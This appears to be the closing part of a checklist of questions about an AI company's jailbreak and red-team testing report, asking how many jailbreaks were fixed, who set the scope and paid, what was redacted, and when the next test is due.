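- How many jailbreaks the company fixed before release, how many of them several teams found, and whether anyone attacked the fixed version
- Who chose the scope, who paid, and what the company redacted or delayed, with the reason
- When the next test is due, and how readers will learn of changes before then
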